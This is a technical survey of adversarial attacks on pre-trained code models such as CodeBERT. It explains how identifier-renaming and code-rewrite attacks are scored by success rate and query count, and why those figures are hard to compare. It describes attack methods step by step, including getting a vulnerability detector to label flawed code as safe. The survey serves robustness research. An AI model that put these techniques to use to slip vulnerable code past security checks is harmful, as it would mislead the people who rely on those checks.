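# Comparing query budgets and success rates across attack studies on code models

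## How an attack on a code model is run and scored

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns a label or a description. Some code models mark functions as vulnerable or safe, some judge whether two functions do the same job, and others write one-sentence summaries. An adversarial attack on a code model searches for an edit that makes the model give a wrong answer without changing the program's behaviour. Researchers call such an edit semantics-preserving, the edited program an adversarial example, and the model under attack the victim model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, counted 68 papers on such attacks, on backdoors planted during training, and on defences against both.

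Most people who run these attacks want to test a model or collect examples for retraining it. The attacks also raise a security concern. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* that an attacker could leave a vulnerability in a program and still get the model to label it "non-vulnerable".

Attacks usually target pre-trained models such as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5 and PLBART. CodeBERT, for example, was trained on a large corpus of code and accompanying English text. A research group fine-tunes one of these models, training it further on examples of a single task. The resulting weights are called a checkpoint. Each group may do this differently, so two groups reporting an attack on "CodeBERT" may well have attacked different checkpoints.

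### One function under attack

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, illustrate their attack, ALERT, on a very short C function:

```
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Suppose a fine-tuned CodeBERT labels a function correctly. The attacker may rename the function's variable `buffer`, as long as every occurrence gets the same new name. This is called identifier substitution, and it doesn't change what the program computes.

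Yang and colleagues print no confidences for this function, so the ones here are invented, as are the candidate names except `queue`, which ALERT did find. The victim starts with a confidence of 0.80 in the correct label. ALERT first measures how much the variable matters. It replaces each occurrence of `buffer` with a placeholder for an unknown word, runs the victim, and adds up the drops in confidence. In a longer function, these sums determine which variable to attack first. ALERT then tries the names on its list. The confidence falls to 0.74 with `buf`, 0.61 with `data`, and 0.46 with `queue`. Since there are only two labels, the victim now predicts the wrong one, and the attack stops because it has succeeded.

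If no name had flipped the label, ALERT would have kept the one that lowered the confidence most and moved on to the next variable. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step and never goes back. When it runs out of variables, ALERT starts a second, genetic search. Suppose the greedy search found that `x` was the most damaging name for variable `a`, `y` for `b` and `z` for `c`. The genetic search begins with three programs, each containing just one of those renames. It combines them, adds random replacements, and keeps the programs that leave the victim model least confident in the correct label. If no program has flipped the label after a set number of rounds, the search stops and the input counts as a failure.

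An older attack, MHM, also succeeds on `buffer_empty` by renaming the variable to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Few programmers would pick that name for a buffer, but the code still runs the same way.

Renaming probably works because victim models learn to rely on names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced MHM in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, where they attacked classifiers that sort programs by the exercise they solve. In one program, they changed `sushu`, the Chinese pinyin for "prime number", to `maxindex`, and the victim model predicted the wrong exercise. They attribute the error to the name having been a strong clue to the label, even though it doesn't affect what the program does.

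### The four parts of an attack

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) splits an attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints and a search algorithm. The paper studies attacks on models of English text, but this scheme fits code just as well.

An attack's goal defines what counts as success. For a classifier, the goal is nearly always to produce any wrong label, which is called an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which can be far harder. In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) fooled a 66-way authorship classifier on 73.39% of inputs when any wrong author counted, but on only 6.4% when it had to be a chosen author. Summaries need a different criterion because they have no single right answer. Du and colleagues count an attack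 as successful when the BLEU score between the new summary and the reference summary is zero. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and the usual variant, BLEU-4, looks at sequences of up to four words. A decent paraphrase may share no four-word sequence with the reference, so this is a looser standard for a wrong output than a changed label.

Attacks are often allowed only to rename identifiers, but some also rewrite structure. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) gives an example in which the victim model classifies a sorting function as "sort" with 96.52% confidence. After the function's `for` loops are changed to equivalent `while` loops and `a` and `n` are renamed to `t` and `len`, the model classifies it as "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence, though the function still sorts.

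Constraints rule out some edits that the allowed changes would permit. Du and colleagues require an altered program to follow its language's syntax and produce the same results as the original on the same input. Many papers add that the new names should look natural. For some tasks, the choice of names can also change the correct answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* with a function `avg_velocity` that divides `distance` by `time`. Renaming these to `density`, `mass` and `volume` leaves the division unchanged but changes the function's correct description, so a model that then describes density has made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept only replacement names close in meaning to the originals, as measured by word embeddings (vectors that place related words near each other).

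The search algorithm is the rule for choosing which altered program to try next. ALERT uses a greedy rule, while MHM picks a variable and its new name at random. MHM then compares one minus the victim model's confidence in the correct label before and after the rename. If confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.70, this value rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and MHM always keeps the rename. If confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the value halves to 0.10, and MHM keeps the rename half the time. Accepting some renames that raise confidence lets MHM leave dead ends where a greedy search would stay.

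The allowed changes and constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of all altered programs an attack could try for one input. The replacement names or rewrites available to the attack are the candidate pool. Search spaces are large even for small functions. With *W* names to change and *T* candidates for each, Yoo and colleagues' formula for word substitution gives (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 variants. Five variables with thirty candidates each give about 28.6 million variants, or slightly fewer in code, where two variables in one scope cannot share a name. A single greedy pass tries at most 150 of these variants.

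A larger search space also makes an attack more likely to succeed, whatever the algorithm. Yoo and colleagues explain that a looser definition of an acceptable example admits more candidates, which raises the chance that one of them fools the victim model. MHM could choose the name `qmp_async_cmd_handler` because it draws from a large fixed vocabulary, whereas ALERT uses a pre-trained model to generate names that suit the surrounding code. A high success rate may therefore reflect a good search algorithm or just a loose definition of an acceptable example.

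### What the attacker can see and spend

Nearly all the attacks discussed here are black-box attacks that rely on scores. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting in detail. For a classification task, the attacker can submit code and read the victim model's confidence in each class, but cannot see its weights, gradients or private training data. With labels alone, the attacker would learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. For summarization, the attacker sees only the generated text. DAMP, the attack in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), is instead a white-box method that computes gradients through the model to find its edits.

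The setting also favors the attacker because the benchmark supplies the correct label or reference summary, which guides the search. Duan and colleagues therefore describe their aim as controlled robustness testing, and do not claim to show an attack that works on a live service without labels.

A query is one run of the victim model on one altered program. Yang and colleagues note that remotely hosted models often limit how frequently a user may query them, and Du and colleagues add that a large number of requests looks suspicious. A query cap is the largest number of queries an attack may make for one input. *XOXO* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI coding assistants, sets an explicit cap, and its renaming search runs until it finds a change that breaks the model or reaches the maximum number of queries. MHM instead limits the number of iterations, and ALERT's genetic stage limits the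 number of rounds.

### Recurring tasks and datasets

In clone detection, the model reads two functions and decides whether they are equivalent. The standard dataset is BigCloneBench, with over six million true clone pairs and 260,000 false ones from Java projects. Yang and colleagues cut it down to a balanced sample with 4,000 test pairs, which Du and colleagues reused. Attacks typically edit only one function of the pair.

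Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether a function contains a security flaw, and papers test it on very different data. Devign consists of 27,318 C functions, including `buffer_empty`, from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. The OWASP Benchmark is a Java test suite for evaluating vulnerability detection tools. Fine-tuned CodeBERT has a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 98.70% on OWASP in Du and colleagues' study, and below 64% on Devign in Yang and colleagues'. Duan and colleagues used an executable subset of a third source of test programs, Juliet, so that they could run altered programs and check their behaviour.

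Authorship attribution means naming the programmer who wrote a file. The data come from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Only 660 Python files remain after cleaning, 132 of them for testing, so a single file can shift a success rate by nearly a percentage point. For code summarization, where the model writes a short description of a function, the usual source is CodeSearchNet. It covers six programming languages, and Du and colleagues use the Java part.

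### The attacks by name

Nine attacks come up repeatedly, as new proposals or as baselines for later ones:

- MHM (2020) renames identifiers at random and accepts or rejects each rename by the change in the victim's confidence.
- ACCENT (2021), Zhou and colleagues' attack on comment generation, finds a few names of similar meaning for each identifier, picks the most damaging one, and makes the replacements in order of importance.
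- WIR-Random, which Du and colleagues include in their comparison, ranks identifiers by how much the victim's output changes when "UNK" takes their place, then gives them random new names in that order.
- ALERT (2022) takes natural-looking names from a pre-trained model and searches greedily, then genetically.
- BeamAttack (2023) is Du and colleagues' own proposal. It groups identifiers by the kind of statement they occur in, starts with the groups most likely to yield a success, and carries several promising variants forward at once (a beam search).
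- CODA (2023), from Tian and colleagues, borrows loop structures and names from training programs of the class that the victim ranks second, which shrinks the space it has to search.
- RNNS (2023), the nearest-neighbour attack behind the authorship figures above, represents real variable names as vectors. It extrapolates from the replacements that have lowered confidence so far and tries the names nearest to that point.
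- ITGen (2025) learns from failed attempts. Huang, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, encode each variant as a string of bits and use Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for choosing the next trial from earlier results, to predict which variant to test.
- Strike (2026), from Duan and colleagues, has a large language model insert dead code, rewrite control structures and reorder statements. If the victim still holds, it renames identifiers greedily.

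### Two numbers per attack

Papers usually summarize an attack with two figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible inputs, meaning those the study attacks and counts, for which the attack finds a program that fools the victim. Du and colleagues, for instance, skip programs that the victim already misclassifies and, for renaming attacks, programs with no identifier to change. Average model queries (AMQ) is the mean number of queries per attacked input. Yang and colleagues call it NoQ, and the RNNS paper calls it QT. The `buffer_empty` walk-through would count as five queries, two with a placeholder and three with candidate names.

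An attack's success rate can vary widely between tasks, even against the same pre-trained model. Yang and colleagues report that ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT was 53.62% for vulnerability detection on Devign and 27.79% for clone detection. CodeBERT's clean accuracy was 63.76% on the first task and 96.97% on the second. A higher success rate in one paper than in another therefore doesn't by itself show that the attack is stronger, especially when the papers also differ in their checkpoints, candidate pools and stopping rules.

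## What a success rate and a query count measure

ALERT's success rate of 53.62% on Devign covers only functions that CodeBERT classified correctly before the attack. CodeBERT had already misclassified more than a third of the test set. Multiplying the success rate by CodeBERT's original accuracy gives the share of all test functions that ALERT flipped, and adding CodeBERT's original error rate to that share gives its error rate under attack.

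### From eligible inputs to the whole test set

Call the victim's clean accuracy *a* and the success rate on correctly handled inputs *s*, and suppose for the moment that every correctly handled input is eligible. Out of *N* inputs, the victim gets *aN* right, and the attack flips a share *s* of those. Dividing by *N* gives three rates over the whole test set:

- The attack flips *a* · *s* of all inputs.
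- The victim's robust accuracy, the share it gets right both before and after the attack, is *a* · (1 − *s*).
- The victim's error rate after the attack is 1 − *a* · (1 − *s*). A study that counted the victim's original errors as successes would report this as its success rate.

Devign's test set has 2,732 functions, and at 63.76% accuracy CodeBERT classifies about 1,742 of them correctly. ALERT flips about 934 of those, or 54%, and leaves about 808 correct. The flipped functions are 34% of the whole test set, and the model's robust accuracy is 30%, which is an error rate of 70%. The same run can therefore be reported as 34%, 54% or 70%, and someone who saw those figures in three different papers would probably think they described attacks of very different strength.

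| ALERT against CodeBERT | Devign | BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, *a* | 63.76% | 96.97% |
| Success rate, *s* | 53.62% | 27.79% |
| Share of all inputs flipped, *a* · *s* | 34.2% | 26.9% |
| Robust accuracy, *a* · (1 − *s*) | 29.6% | 70.0% |
| Error rate after the attack | 70.4% | 30.0% |
| Error rate with no attack, 1 − *a* | 36.2% | 3.0% |

ALERT's success rate is almost twice as high on Devign as on clone detection. The gap is smaller when measured as a share of all inputs: ALERT flips the model's prediction on 34% of them for Devign and 27% for clone detection. The gap in error rate after the attack is wider again, mostly because the model already gets 36% of Devign inputs wrong before the attack.

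The conversion also works in reverse. Papers on attacks against text classifiers often print the accuracy before the attack, *a*, and after it, *r*, which give a success rate of *s* = 1 − *r*/*a*. For example, *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on movie reviews from 90.4% to 10.5%, a success rate of 88.4%.

Robust accuracy depends on both the victim and how long the search ran. An attack succeeds on an input if any variant it tries fools the victim. If each variant had an independent 0.5% chance of doing that, *k* tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.995^*k*, which is 39% for 100 tries and 92% for 500. Real variants aren't independent, since when thirty names for a variable fail to fool the victim, the thirty-first will often fail as well. Still, running the same search longer can only add successes, so the measured robust accuracy is an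 upper bound on the victim's accuracy if someone tried every program in the search space.

### Inputs that the study skips

The formulas above assume that the attack can modify every input the model handles correctly. A renaming attack can't, because some programs have no name it may change. Yang and colleagues count only programs with at least one local variable. Their tool looks only for variables that the snippet defines and initializes, and it excludes any whose name matches a field name.

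Let *e* be the share of correctly handled inputs that are eligible. If the study leaves the others out of the success rate, the attack flips *a* · *e* · *s* of the whole test set, and robust accuracy rises to *a* · (1 − *e* · *s*), since the victim still handles every ineligible program correctly. With *e* = 0.9, ALERT's 53.62% on Devign would mean that it flipped 31% of all functions instead of 34%, and that robust accuracy was 33% instead of 30%. If the study had counted the skipped programs as failures, it would have reported *e* · *s*, or 48%, for the same run.

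Papers rarely report *e*, but readers can sometimes calculate it. Yang and colleagues report six success rates for authorship attribution, and each corresponds to a whole number of files out of 109. For instance, ALERT's 35.78% against CodeBERT is 39 out of 109. CodeBERT's accuracy of 90.35% on the 132 test files means it got about 119 right, so about ten correct files seem to have been excluded, presumably because they had no variable to rename. That makes *e* about 109/119, or 0.92. The simple formula gives a robust accuracy of 58.0%, while counting files directly gives 80 out of 132, or 60.6%.

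The denominator of a success rate can vary even within one results table. Du and colleagues skip programs without identifiers only for renaming attacks, but their comparison also includes StyleTransfer, which applies common structural rewrites such as exchanging `for` and `while` loops. StyleTransfer doesn't need a name to change, so it may be tested on a slightly larger set of programs.

A success rate also averages over the different kinds of error the victim can make. In vulnerability detection, a security team cares most about vulnerable functions that the victim relabels as safe. On a set split evenly between the two classes, an attack that flipped every vulnerable function and no safe one would score 50%, and so would an attack that flipped half of each class. Duan and colleagues report the classes separately. Strike made CodeBERT label 99.23% of the eligible vulnerable functions as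 safe and 98.50% of the eligible safe ones as vulnerable.

### When the output is a sentence

For summarization there is no label to flip, and the usual rule is that an attack succeeds when BLEU-4 falls to zero. BLEU-4 combines four precisions. The precision *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the generated summary that also occur in the reference summary, and

BLEU-4 = *B* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4),

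where *B* is a penalty for summaries shorter than the reference. Because the precisions multiply, a single zero makes the whole score zero. A summary that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero however many single words the two have in common.

`buffer_empty` again serves as the example, with an invented reference summary, "returns true if the buffer is empty". If the victim writes "returns true if the buffer is full" after an attack, one changed word has made the summary the opposite of the truth. The precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and BLEU-4 is 0.81, so the attack counts as a failure. If the victim instead writes "returns true if buffer has no data", the summary is good, but its longest match with the reference is three words, "returns true if". BLEU-4 is therefore zero, and the attack counts as a success.

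So the criterion can err in both directions. Du and colleagues interpret a score of zero to mean that the summary does not match the reference at all, which is too strong a claim for BLEU-4 as defined above. Duan and colleagues describe the criterion more narrowly, as a loss of four-word overlap, which is safer.

The score also depends on the software that computes it. Many BLEU implementations smooth it, for instance by adding one to both the matches and the totals for sequences of two or more words, so that short texts score zero less often. With that smoothing, "returns true if buffer has no data" scores 0.36 and the attack fails. A summary would score zero only if it shared no words with the reference, not even "the". The BLEU test in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, uses no smoothing and by default requires a score of zero, within a tiny rounding tolerance.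 Two groups could therefore both write "BLEU-4 = 0" in their papers but apply very different standards.

The conversions above don't apply to summaries, because a label flip means that the victim's answer changed from right to wrong, while a fall to zero in a summary's score means that the victim's wording moved away from one person's wording. CodeBERT's average BLEU-4 of 18.75 (on a scale of 0 to 100) in Du and colleagues' study measures overlap, so multiplying it by a success rate gives nothing meaningful. The counterpart of *a* would be the share of inputs whose summary scores above zero before the attack.

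Some summaries score zero before anyone edits the program. If a study includes them, they count as successes even though the attack did nothing. Let *z* be the share of inputs that start at zero and *s* the success rate on the rest. The reported rate is then *z* + (1 − *z*) · *s*. If 30% of summaries started at zero and the attack worked on half of the others, the study would report 65%. Duan and colleagues therefore attack only inputs with a starting score above zero. This removes the automatic successes but keeps summaries that share just one four-word sequence with the reference, where changing a single word can be enough to bring the score to zero.

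An alternative is to require a drop of a certain size. Jha and Reddy (2022), in *CodeAttack*, count an attack on a generation model as successful when output quality falls by at least a set threshold. A summary that goes from 0.80 to 0.30 would pass with a threshold of 0.10 and fail the zero rule, while one that goes from 0.05 to zero would do the reverse. On translating code between Java and C#, their attack succeeds on 89.3% of inputs to CodeT5, yet the average quality of the translations falls only from 73.99 to 61.72 on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. Hardly any of those successes can have brought the score to zero. (The attack may also insert or delete operators, as a typo would, so some of its edits can change what the program does.)

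### Successful and failed searches in the mean

Average model queries (AMQ) is a mean over every attacked input, including those where the attack failed. Let *q*(success) be the mean cost of a successful search and *q*(failure) the mean cost of a failed one. Out of *N* attacked inputs, *sN* searches succeed and (1 − *s*)*N* fail. Adding up their costs and dividing by *N* gives

AMQ = *s* · *q*(success) + (1 − *s*) · *q*(failure).

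The number of queries in a successful attack depends on how quickly the search finds an adversarial example, while the number in a failed attack depends mostly on when the attack's designers set it to stop. Du and colleagues point out that the worst-case query count for a greedy search is the number of identifiers times the number of candidates for each.

StyleTransfer is the extreme case. Du and colleagues let it try 500 variants per input. On clone detection against CodeBERT, it succeeded on 0.42% of inputs and averaged 498.12 queries. Nearly all of that average reflects the 500-variant limit. If every failure used the full 500 queries, the formula implies that the successes took about 50 each. The average is therefore almost useless for judging how fast StyleTransfer finds an adversarial example when there is one to find.

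MHM is a less extreme case. In the same study, it could run for up to 100 rounds with 30 candidate names each, or 3,000 queries. Against CodeBERT on clone detection, it succeeded on 47.13% of inputs and averaged 1,884 queries per input. If every failed search used all 3,000 queries, failures would account for about 1,586 of the 1,884, or 84%, and a successful search would take about 630 queries on average.

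The same arithmetic makes an attack look more efficient on an easier victim. MHM averaged only 395 queries against CodeBERT on summarization, where its success rate was 93.80%. Successes there may well have come sooner, but the mean would have dropped a long way anyway because so few searches ran to the end. Du and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why their five attacks together averaged 366 queries on summarization and more than 1,000 on each of the other two tasks.

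Adding a second search stage has the opposite effect. ALERT runs its genetic stage only on inputs where the greedy stage failed. When Yang and colleagues ran the greedy stage alone, it used 82.57% fewer queries than their MHM baseline. The full attack used 49.62% fewer, so the genetic stage nearly tripled the number of queries. On Devign, it raised the success rate against CodeBERT from 49.42% to 53.62%. Whether that gain justifies the extra queries depends on the resources each query takes, which the mean query count doesn't measure.

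Failed searches produce censored observations, meaning that the true value is known only to lie beyond some point. If a search stops at 200 queries without success, it would have needed more than 200. The number might be 201 or 20,000, or the search space may contain no adversarial example at all. Averaging 200 with the query counts from successful searches treats a lower bound as the number of queries needed.

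### One log, several rankings

In an invented example with ten inputs, attack A succeeds on four, after 20, 30, 40 and 60 queries, and stops at 200 queries on each of the other six. Attack B succeeds on six, after 150, 180, 300, 400, 700 and 900 queries, and stops at 2,000 on each of the other four.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a cap of 100 queries | 40% | 0% |
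| Success rate at a cap of 200 | 40% | 20% |
| Success rate at a cap of 1,000 | 40% | 60% |
| Mean queries over all inputs | 135 | 1,063 |
| Mean queries over successes only | 37.5 | 438.3 |
| Total queries per success | 337.5 | 1,771.7 |

The last three rows use each attack's own stopping point. A paper that reported only success rate and query count would give 40% and 135 queries for A, and 60% and 1,063 queries for B. Neither attack is better on both measures, and these figures don't show the query cap at which B overtakes A. The log shows that A leads at caps up to 399 queries, the attacks tie from 400 to 699, and B leads from 700 onwards.

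The order of the means can also flip without either attack getting better or worse at finding adversarial examples. If A continued its failed searches to 2,000 queries, as B does, its mean would rise from 135 to 1,215, above B's 1,063. If B stopped at 900 queries instead of 2,000, it would keep all six successes and its mean would fall to 623. B's designers couldn't know beforehand that 900 was enough, but they could tune the stopping point on other data. A paper that did this would report a large gain in "efficiency" from the same search algorithm.

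Averaging over successes only drops the stopping points of the failures, but it introduces a different distortion because the two averages then cover different inputs. Raising the cap from 200 to 1,000 takes B from two successes averaging 165 queries to six averaging 438, so B looks slower even though it solves four more inputs. One could compare the attacks on the inputs that both of them solve, but that requires knowing which inputs those are. A's four successes might all be among B's six, or the two attacks might have no successes in common and together solve all ten inputs.

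Queries per success is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes, or AMQ/*s*. It includes the queries made in failed attacks, which makes sense for someone collecting adversarial examples to retrain a model, who doesn't much mind which programs the examples come from. A needs far fewer queries per success than B when each attack stops at its own point. If both continued to a shared cap of 1,000 and A had no further successes, A would need 1,537.5 queries per success and B 1,105. Someone who wants to disguise one particular function has little use for this number and needs the success rate at whatever cap the service allows.

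When both attacks do run to a shared cap, the mean and the success rate turn out to be two views of the same data. Let *S*(*k*) be the success rate after *k* queries. Then

AMQ at cap *C* = the sum of 1 − *S*(*k*) for *k* = 0, 1, …, *C* − 1.

An attack makes query number *k* + 1 only on inputs it hasn't solved after *k* queries, and 1 − *S*(*k*) is the share of such inputs, so the mean query count is the sum of 1 − *S*(*k*) from *k* = 0 to one below the cap. For A at a cap of 200, the sum is 20 + 9 + 8 + 14 + 84 = 135. On a success-versus-query curve, which plots *S* against the cap, this mean is the area above the curve. The curve thus gives both the success rate and the mean query count for every cap up to the largest one tested. Lv and colleagues do something similar for text classifiers, counting successes at six caps from 30 to 750 queries on short reviews and from 100 to 2,500 on longer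 ones.

### What counts as a query

All of this assumes that everybody counts queries in the same way. The `buffer_empty` example came to five queries, two with a placeholder and three with candidate names. A study that also counted the run on the original function would make it six. One that counted only candidate names would make it three. The choices that matter are these:

- **The run on the original program.** The attack needs the victim's starting confidence, and the study needs to know whether the victim was right. This adds only one query per input, which is trivial for an attack that averages 2,000 and noticeable for one that averages 30.
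- **Importance ranking.** ALERT tests each occurrence of each variable separately. A function with five variables that each occur eight times costs 40 queries before ALERT tries a single new name. Lv and colleagues explicitly add the ranking stage and the replacement stage together.
- **Batches.** A graphics processor can run many variants at once. If the third of thirty names flips the label but the attack has already sent all thirty to the victim, one can record either three queries or thirty. Yang and colleagues' pseudocode stops at the first name that works, while their description in words has the attack build the list of variants, send it to the victim and then look for a success.
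- **Repeats.** A search may try the same program more than once, and a cache can return the stored answer without running the victim again. By the definition used here, a query is a run of the victim, so a cached answer costs nothing.
- **Earlier inputs.** BufferSearch keeps a table of how much each replacement lowered the victim's confidence on previous texts and skips replacements with a poor record. The cost of one input then depends on how many others came before it.

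Including importance ranking in a query count can change it noticeably. Jha and Reddy's attack ranks every token in the program, including keywords and brackets, by masking each in turn and querying the victim model. They report an average of 26.43 queries per input against CodeBERT on code translation. If that figure includes the ranking, the inputs can't average more than 26 tokens, which would be very short for functions. Otherwise, it covers only the replacements and isn't directly comparable with an ALERT figure that includes ranking.

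Repeated queries can affect the count just as much. ALERT's genetic stage produces 64 new variants per round and runs for at least ten rounds. If a function has one renameable variable and thirty candidate names, the greedy stage will have tried all thirty without success before the genetic stage starts. The published procedure, followed exactly, would then generate at least 640 more variants, all of them programs already tested on the victim model. These would add nothing to the query count if results were cached, but otherwise they would add at least 640 queries for an input on which the attack could not succeed.

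A query count may or may not include queries made on earlier inputs. In Lv and colleagues' main experiments, the table starts empty and fills up during the attack, so the reported queries include those used to build it. In a further test, they built tables from between 1,000 and 10,000 other texts before attacking the usual 1,000. Building those tables also took queries, which an average over only the final 1,000 texts would leave out.

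These choices are all valid, but researchers can easily change them in software without noticing. In TextAttack, for example, the query budget and the results cache are both optional, and the budget is infinite by default.

### Helper models and running time

Many attacks also run a model other than the victim. ALERT uses a pre-trained model to propose names for each occurrence of a variable and then score how well they fit. Jha and Reddy use CodeBERT in a similar way. These runs don't count as queries because they don't call the victim.

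The omission is harder to ignore for Strike because its helper is a large language model. Duan and colleagues report an average of 5.4 helper requests per attacked input for clone detection, 3.7 for vulnerability detection and 4.2 for summarization. Each request produces ten candidate rewrites of one block of code, or about 54 candidates per input on clone detection. Strike's AMQ against CodeBERT on that task is 906, so adding the 5.4 helper requests would barely change it.

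Adding helper requests to CodeBERT queries would be a mistake, because they take different amounts of computation. The default helper, OpenChat-3.5, has about 7 billion parameters, while CodeBERT has about 125 million. CodeBERT also classifies a program in a single pass, whereas the helper writes its ten rewrites token by token. One helper request may therefore take as much computation as hundreds of queries. An attacker facing a remote service that limits or monitors queries can mostly ignore the helper requests, since the service never sees them, but they could account for much of the computation when a tester runs everything on one machine.

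The choice of helper model can also change the query count. Duan and colleagues replaced the helper OpenChat-3.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and attacked CodeGPT on vulnerability detection. The average query count fell from 1,409 to 332, and the success rate from 98.82% to 91.54%. Both versions are called Strike and use the same allowed changes and search algorithm.

Many papers report running time, which covers the helper's work as well as the queries, but it also depends on the hardware, the batch size, the quality of the implementation and, for a helper on someone else's server, the connection speed. When Strike attacked CodeBERT on clone detection, switching between the same two helpers raised its queries by 1% and its running time by about a third. On summarization, it made slightly fewer queries with GPT-5-nano but took about 57% longer.

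Du and colleagues found the same mismatch between attacks. StyleTransfer averaged 446 queries to MHM's 1,614, but it took 14.72 minutes per input to MHM's 4.39 because rewriting the code was slow. ACCENT made fewer queries than WIR-Random, 160 against 213, but took about five times as long. A faster program for rewriting loops could cut StyleTransfer's running time considerably without reducing its query count, so an attacker facing a rate limit would gain very little.

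## What the attack papers disclose about their settings

To compare two published success rates, a reader needs to know which programs each study attacked, which replacement names the attack could try, when an unsuccessful attack stopped, and how the researchers counted queries. Papers disclose these settings very unevenly.

Three of the attacks in the table have not been described yet. CARROT (2022) renames identifiers and inserts dead code (statements that never affect the result). Tian and colleagues describe it as a hill-climbing search that uses the victim model's gradients, so it needs more than black-box access. *AACEGEN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the victim model's attention (how strongly it weighs each part of the input) to decide which parts of a program to change first. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks vulnerability detectors with a particle swarm, a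 group of candidate programs that each move towards the best renamings found so far. The search switches between renaming and structural rewrites when one stops making progress.

"Not stated" marks a setting that the researchers don't report. A dash doesn't imply that they left anything out.

| Attack | Tasks and data | Victims and clean accuracy | Candidates | Limit on the search | Eligible inputs | Query figure | Runs |
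|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM, 2020 | Sorting programs by exercise | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| CARROT, 2022 | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| ALERT, 2022 | Vulnerabilities (Devign), clones (BigCloneBench), authorship (Code Jam) | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT: 63.65–97.36% | Top 30 of 60 per occurrence | Genetic rounds: 5 per variable, at least 10 | Correctly classified, with a local variable | Normalised plot and percentage reductions | Not stated |
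| CodeAttack, 2022 | Translation, repair, summarization | CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, RoBERTa: CodeBLEU 61.13–87.03, BLEU 16.47–26.17 | 50 predictions per token | 40% of tokens changed | Not stated | Raw mean | Not stated |
| CODA, 2023 | ALERT's three, plus functionality (Open Judge) and defects (CodeChef) | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5: 63.65–98.79% | Names from 64 similar programs | Stops when name pairs run out | Correctly classified | Normalised plot and percentage reductions | 10 |
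| RNNS, 2023 | ALERT's three, plus Java250, Python800 and C1000 | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5: 63.65–97.84% | 60 per step | 6 steps per variable | Not stated | Raw mean per input | Not stated |
| BeamAttack, 2023 | Clones, vulnerabilities (OWASP), summarization | CodeBERT: 98.70% on OWASP | — | — | Correctly handled, with an identifier | Raw mean per attacked input | — |
| AACEGEN, 2024 | Nine subjects | — | — | Maximum number of code changes | — | — | — |
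| ITGen, 2025 | Understanding and generation tasks | Nine models | — | — | — | — | — |
| HogVul, 2026 | Vulnerabilities (Devign, DiverseVul, BigVul, D2A) | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5: no accuracy in the proceedings version | No number in the proceedings version | No number in the proceedings version | Definition left to an appendix | Success rate per query, in an appendix | 10 |
| Strike, 2026 | Clones (BigCloneBench), vulnerabilities (Juliet), summarization (CodeSearchNet) | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5: 63.62–96.85%, BLEU-4 18.75–20.40 | 30 per identifier; 5 of 10 rewrites per block | Gives up after repeated failures to improve | Correctly classified, or BLEU-4 above zero | Normalised plot; some raw means | 3 |

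### Limits that grow with the program

ALERT and RNNS limit rounds, CodeAttack and AACEGEN limit how much of the program may change, and CODA continues until it has no names left to try. None of the limits in the table caps queries directly, so the number of queries an attack may make depends on the program.

ALERT's ceiling follows from its settings: one ranking query per occurrence of each variable, up to 30 names per variable in the greedy stage, and 64 variants per round in the genetic stage. Yang and colleagues set the number of rounds to five times the number of variables, or to ten if that is larger. For *v* variables with *o* occurrences in total, and no cache to remove repeats, ALERT can make up to

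*o* + 30*v* + 64 · max(5*v*, 10)

queries. RNNS first replaces each variable with 16 fixed short names to see how much the victim's output varies. It then takes up to six steps per variable and tries 60 names at each, so its ceiling is 16*v* + 360*v* = 376*v*.

The maximum number of queries in Strike's renaming stage grows quadratically with the number of variables, *v*. The stage tries all 30 names for every variable, keeps the best renaming, and repeats the process with the remaining variables. This takes up to 30*v* queries in the first pass, 30(*v* − 1) in the second, and 15*v*(*v* + 1) in total if the stage runs to the end. MHM, with 100 iterations of 30 names, can make 3,000 queries on any program, however many variables it has.

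| Variables (8 occurrences each) | MHM | ALERT | RNNS | Strike, renaming stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 716 | 752 | 90 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1,790 | 1,880 | 450 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,580 | 3,760 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 7,160 | 7,520 | 6,300 |

MHM may make about four times as many queries as ALERT or RNNS on a function with two variables, but less than half as many on one with twenty. So when a paper compares MHM with a newer attack, the two have different budgets on nearly every input, with MHM's being larger on datasets of short functions and smaller on datasets of long ones.

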